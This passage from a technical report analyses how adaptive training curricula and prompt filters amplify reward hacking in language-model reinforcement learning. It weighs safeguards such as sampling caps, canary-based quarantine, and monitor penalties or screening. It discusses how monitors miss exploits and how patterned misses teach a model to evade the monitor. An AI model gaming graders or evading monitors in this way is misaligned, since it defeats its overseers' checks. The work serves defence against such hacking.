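| 5% of draws uniform | 1.8% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 50% of draws uniform | 1.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Clip lowered from 6 to 1 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

A cap on sampling weight slows honest breakthroughs as well as exploits, because the sampler receives only the mean reward, which rises in both cases. On tasks the model otherwise always fails, an honest skill follows the same growth equation as an exploit. If the weight triples once 10% of rollouts succeed, the success rate reaches 50% after 16.1 time units, or 17.1 if the weight is capped at double, whichever behaviour is spreading. Under this rule, a cap slows gradual honest learning more than it slows a fast exploit, because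 tasks whose mean reward rises for longest get the highest weights.

Caps are more useful when the sampling rule concentrates samples more strongly. With the low temperature that Matiisen and colleagues used, a single rise in reward could send nearly all samples to one environment, which a cap would prevent. But a cap on each environment does not limit the combined share of many flawed environments. In the earlier example of 60 simultaneous exploits, each flawed environment got about 1.1% of the samples, below the cap, but together they got 66%.

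It also does not limit how much sampling concentrates on a few tasks within an environment. In an environment with 50 tasks, level replay gave the five exploited tasks about 48% of the draws. A separate cap on each task, at three times the equal share, would reduce this to about 30%.

For a prompt filter, which has no weights to cap, the equivalent safeguard is a quota on how many groups each environment contributes to an update. Suppose the 100 exploited prompts from the earlier batch of 1,000 all belong to one environment, and a quota holds that environment to 10% of the update. The number of exploited groups in the update falls from 357 to 100. But the run now needs 900 honest mixed groups to fill the update, so it has to draw 5,000 prompts instead of 3,570 and discard about 400 exploited groups after generating them. The quota would waste honest groups in the same way if the model had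 just learned something legitimate in that environment.

Sampling a share of tasks uniformly leaves fewer draws for the adaptive rule. The 5% share that Graves and colleagues used ensures that every task can still be sampled, but it barely reduces amplification. Halving the extra samples that an exploited environment receives requires a uniform share of 50%, which also halves the extra samples for every skill learned without an exploit.

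Uniform draws also guarantee each environment a minimum weight. With the published settings, a separate minimum would rarely matter, since even if reward were rising in 60 environments at once, each environment with flat reward would keep 58% of its equal share. Minimums matter more under sharp sampling rules, which can otherwise give an environment too few rollouts to show whether its reward has changed. The drawback is more rollouts on tasks the model has mastered or cannot solve.

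Lowering the clip gives the best trade-off in the table. A fast climb gets much of its score from its first few steps, before the environment's measured variability has risen to match, and a lower clip reduces the score from those steps. It also reduces the extra weight given after a first success from 50% to 7%, which matters because extra samples speed up an exploit most when they come early. However, legitimate first successes lose the same extra weight, and a slow exploit keeps most of its weight. In a noisy environment, a clip at 1 would cap about half of all ordinary readings, so the sampler would respond less to real progress there.

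### Resetting scores after a repair

After engineers repair a grader, the sampler still has a history based on the old one. Resetting that history sets the environment's average progress to 0 and takes the first reward under the new grader as the starting point, so the drop in reward does not count as a change. In the earlier example, where the repair came 30 steps after an exploit saturated, the environment kept 1.5 times its normal weight. A reset would return the weight to normal at once.

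Engineers should reset the task scores too, along with any record returns or counts of zero-variance groups. In Zarov and colleagues' run, marking all of an environment's tasks as untried would make the sampler revisit every one, which would take 800 rollouts for 50 tasks. Those rollouts would also show which tasks still reward the exploit.

Frequent resets would disable the curriculum. The 305 fixes in that run went to 114 repositories, or about 2.7 each. If every fix had triggered a reset, these environments would have lost their history about every 75 steps, but the average is meant to cover 140 steps. Many of the fixes did not affect rewards, so it makes sense to reset only after those that did.

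Rewards that arrive late can also undermine a reset. In that run, a group of rollouts could finish several model updates after it started, so a group that started before a repair might return a reward from the old grader after the reset. Labelling each reward with its grader's version would let the sampler discard these late results.

A reset clears only the sampler's memory, and the model still has the habit it learned.

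### The quarantine rule

The sampling limits apply equally to gains from real improvement and gains from exploiting the reward. Telling them apart requires a canary score, which comes from an expert or a held-out grader and is never used in the reward.

*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive curriculum with a held-out check. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and repair web pages. The reward combines automatic tests, measurements of the rendered page and the opinions of two language-model judges. The held-out check uses a third judge and a panel of designers, whose opinions don't count toward the reward.

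The curriculum adjusts the difficulty of each environment after every step:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β · (success rate − 0.5)

An exploit that works at every level would push the success rate towards 1, so the curriculum would serve harder pages, where fewer honest solutions compete with it. With β = 2, as in the paper's worked example, difficulty would climb by up to one level per step. The curriculum also temporarily retires an environment that has stayed at maximum difficulty for five steps, which could remove a saturated exploit for a while without anyone inspecting it.

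The quarantine rule covers that gap. For each environment it computes

Q = 1 if slope(judge-derived reward) > 0 and slope(canary score) ≤ 0, otherwise Q = 0

Both slopes cover the same window of K_hack steps. When Q is 1, the curriculum removes the environment until a person has reviewed it.

There is little evidence on how well this rule works. Choubey and colleagues report that no quarantine events were unresolved at the end, but they don't say how often the rule was triggered, what the reviewers found or how long the window was. They also didn't train a model without the rule for comparison. Across held-out types of task, the gain in reward exceeded the gain in expert judgement by 0.045, just within their limit of 0.05. That result can't be attributed to the rule alone, because the system also let a judge's question or a page measurement into the reward only after testing it against expert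 choices and against pages built to game it.

Applied literally, the rule would raise many false alarms. If neither score in an environment is changing and the noise in the two is independent, the judge's slope is positive half the time and the canary's slope is zero or negative half the time, so the rule fires at 25% of checks. With 147 such environments, each check would quarantine about 37. The rule would also miss about half of real exploits at any one check, because noise makes a flat canary score appear to rise as often as to fall.

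Requiring the reward's slope to be at least two standard errors above zero would cut the false alarms to one or two per check. A better test, which limits the difference between the two gains, can catch exploits that the original rule misses. For example, if an exploit raises measured reward from 0.2 to 0.8 while honest work improves the canary from 0.2 to 0.25, the original rule triggers no alarm because both slopes are positive.

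The rule also covers only judge-derived reward. One of the seven task families in the study rewards only passing functional tests, so an exploit of those tests could not trigger the rule. For coding environments, engineers would have to apply the rule to the whole measured reward instead.

Even a well-designed canary can flag a legitimate improvement. When a model learns to put its answer where the grader can read it, measured reward jumps, but the score from a canary that finds the answer anywhere in the output stays flat. Human review should clear such a case quickly, though training on that environment is paused in the meantime.

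The effort required depends mostly on the canary. Choubey and colleagues calculate that estimating a signal's agreement with experts to within five percentage points takes about 385 pairs of pages for each aspect of design. A better set of hidden tests takes much less effort to run, but getting a useful slope still takes many rollouts. With 20 rollouts per environment at each end of the window, a real improvement from 0.4 to 0.6 is only about 1.3 standard errors. With 100, it is 2.9, but each check then takes 14,700 rollouts across 147 environments.

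Quarantine can also remove a large share of the environments when flaws are common. In Zarov and colleagues' run, at least 60 environments had a flaw, and quarantining them all at once would have removed 41% of the environments.

### Learning progress measured by the canary

A sampler could calculate learning progress from the canary score instead of waiting for an alarm. It would then draw no extra samples from an environment because of an exploit that leaves the canary score unchanged, but it would still draw more after a real breakthrough.

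However, the absolute value would have to be removed from the formula. Suppose an exploit displaces honest solutions and the canary falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over 20 steps. The absolute rule would raise the environment's share to 1.9%, just as it would for an equal rise, while a signed rule would lower it to about 0.2%. The drawback of any signed rule is that the model gets less practice on skills it is forgetting.

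Grading every rollout twice would take a lot of time with a slow canary. If the canary graded one group in ten, an environment at the starting batch size would get a reading about every seven steps. Level replay and the prompt filter would still use measured reward unless engineers changed them too, so the exploited tasks could keep most of their environment's draws. The optimiser would also keep reinforcing the exploit.

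Using the canary this way also gives it a weak influence on training. GRPO does not reinforce behaviour that fools only the canary, because that behaviour earns no reward. But behaviour that fools both graders earns reward and draws extra samples. The canary can't reveal it, so engineers would need a second canary that affects neither the reward nor the sampler.

Adding the canary to the reward would be much riskier, because every rollout that exploited it would gain an advantage. Even making a check visible to the model can reduce its value. In the web-design study, the model could run a tool that reported some of the page measurements at relaxed thresholds, while the reward used stricter, hidden versions. Scores on the visible versions were 0.06 higher than on the hidden ones for familiar types of task, which Choubey and colleagues attribute to the tool being available throughout training.

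Information can also leak into the reward through people, because the same researchers turn failures and expert labels into new questions for the judges. This improves the grader, but later versions of the model then train on part of what the experts once checked independently.

### Penalising or screening flagged rollouts

A monitor checks individual rollouts. Wong and colleagues compared two ways of using a monitor, mainly on the fake-test exploit. A penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged rollout's reward, the same amount a rollout earns for passing the tests. Screening removes the flagged rollout from its group before GRPO computes the advantages. Their monitors were language-model judges and probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

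Ordinary penalties helped little, and most runs still ended up hacking. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking (correlation −0.65), but they could destroy the model's useful behaviour. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers such as a single print statement.

Screening had a different weakness. Even with perfect labels, hacking emerged in four of ten runs. The labels covered only rollouts that rigged the test function and also failed the real tests. A rollout that rigged the function but also solved the problem stayed in its group and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the rigging. The researchers later paired screening with a more sensitive monitor to catch these rollouts too.

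Sensitivity is expensive. The table gives the performance of their coding probe at three thresholds, measured on held-out coding responses.

| Intended false-positive rate | Exploits caught | Clean rollouts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 88% | 40% |

At the most sensitive setting, screening would discard the only honest success on a hard prompt two times in five.

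Wong and colleagues combined several improvements in two further environments. In a medical chat where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, screening with a probe cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2. A judge cut the hacking rate by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. In the second environment, where the model could gain reward by inventing biographical facts, screening with a probe cut the hacking rate by only 9 points, while the judge cut it by 86.2. These runs also changed the thresholds and used easier data, so they are not a clean test of screening against penalties.

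Penalties are weakest on tasks with no honest solution. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, an exploit earned 0.8 on average after penalties, while an honest attempt at a typical problem earned about 1.25. An honest attempt at an impossible problem averages only 0.2, from 0.5 for code that compiles minus 0.3 for false alarms, so GRPO still reinforces the exploit. The penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points to reverse this. Learnability samplers and prompt filters make the problem worse, because they bring more impossible tasks into training as the exploit spreads.

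### When the filter meets the monitor

A prompt filter normally drops saturated groups, where every rollout earns the same reward, but penalising the exploits a monitor catches can make those rewards differ. If the monitor independently catches each exploit with 90% probability, 81% of groups of 16 exploits will contain both penalised and unpenalised rollouts and so pass the filter.

Their return does not teach the model to stop using the exploit, because every rollout in the group used it and the update reinforces those the monitor missed. If the misses are random, these updates cancel out on average and only add noise. If the misses follow a pattern, the model learns to evade the monitor, which is a risk whenever a monitor influences training.

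Correcting the exploit requires at least one rollout in the group that doesn't use it. If a perfect monitor penalises 15 exploits by 3 points each and the last rollout solves the problem honestly, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87. If it fails instead, it earns 0.5, the same as the penalised exploits, and the filter drops the group. A penalty of 4 points would put the exploits below the honest failure, so training on the group would push the model away from the exploit even on an impossible task.

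The result also depends on what the filter measures. A filter that checks whether all rollouts passed the flawed grader drops the saturated group before the monitor's penalty can take effect, while one that checks total reward keeps the group. But filtering by total reward also ruined the GSM8K run described earlier, so engineers should include the monitor's penalty in the check and exclude minor reward terms.

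Penalties affect the other samplers too. A saturated task normally has a level-replay score of 0, but a monitor that catches 90% of exploits raises its expected score to about 0.5, so the sampler returns to it more often. At the environment level, the penalty can reduce a climb from 0 to 1 to one from 0 to 0.1. However, the rule of Zarov and colleagues divides by recent variability, so without noise the environment's weight would still reach 2.6, compared with 2.8 without the penalty. In practice, chance differences between groups would hide most of such a small climb.

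Screening usually has the opposite effect on a group. If eight rollouts on an impossible prompt use the exploit and eight fail, a perfect monitor removes the eight exploits, the remaining rewards are all equal, and the filter drops the group. The group then neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit.

When an imperfect monitor screens out exploits, their influence on training falls by less than the share it catches. In a group of 16 rollouts with eight exploits and eight failures, a monitor that catches 90% of exploits and flags no failures misses at least one exploit 57% of the time. A single remaining exploit among the eight failures gets an advantage of +2.83, compared with +1 for each exploit before screening. On average, screening leaves 23% of the original push towards the exploit if the code still divides the loss by 16, and 39% if it divides by the number of rollouts left.

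Wong and colleagues note that screening can leave many groups without useful variation and so shrink the effective batch. Refilling the batch solves this but requires sampling more prompts. If perfect screening removed the variance from all 100 exploited prompts in the earlier example, the run would need about 5,560 prompts to fill a batch of 1,000 useful groups, compared with 3,570 without screening, but none of those groups would come from exploited prompts.

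It is better to run the monitor before the filter, although this means checking rollouts that the filter will then discard. A monitor that runs after the filter, as Xiaomi's online check does, misses the saturated groups and so undercounts exploits. Groups that lose their variance through screening also stay in the batch and take up space, because the filter has already run.

Filtering out a whole group also removes the KL penalty, a mild protection that the researchers kept on screened rollouts.

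### Simulating a curriculum before the run

Deng and colleagues' simulator can compare training orders before a run, and the orders they chose with it delayed hacking considerably. Across eight orders, the simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79. But each order was fixed in advance, and an adaptive sampler has no fixed order to simulate because it sets the order during training.

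The method might still work if the sampler ran inside the simulation. The simulator labels each outcome as correct, hacking or other, so it could compute the measured rewards, and the sampler's formula could use them to select the next prompts. Deng and colleagues did not test this. Errors might build up faster than with a fixed prompt order, because one wrong reward can change which prompts come next.

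Such a simulation would let engineers compare caps, clips and uniform shares over hundreds of simulated runs that each take little compute. They would first need real runs in which the exploit appears and someone has labelled it, so the method can't warn of an unknown exploit. The simulation would also need data from several environments, since the existing simulator covers coding prompts that all share one flaw.

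The alternative is to replace adaptive sampling with the safest fixed order the simulator finds. The run would then use more rollouts on groups without variance, and it could not adjust if the model learned faster or slower than predicted.
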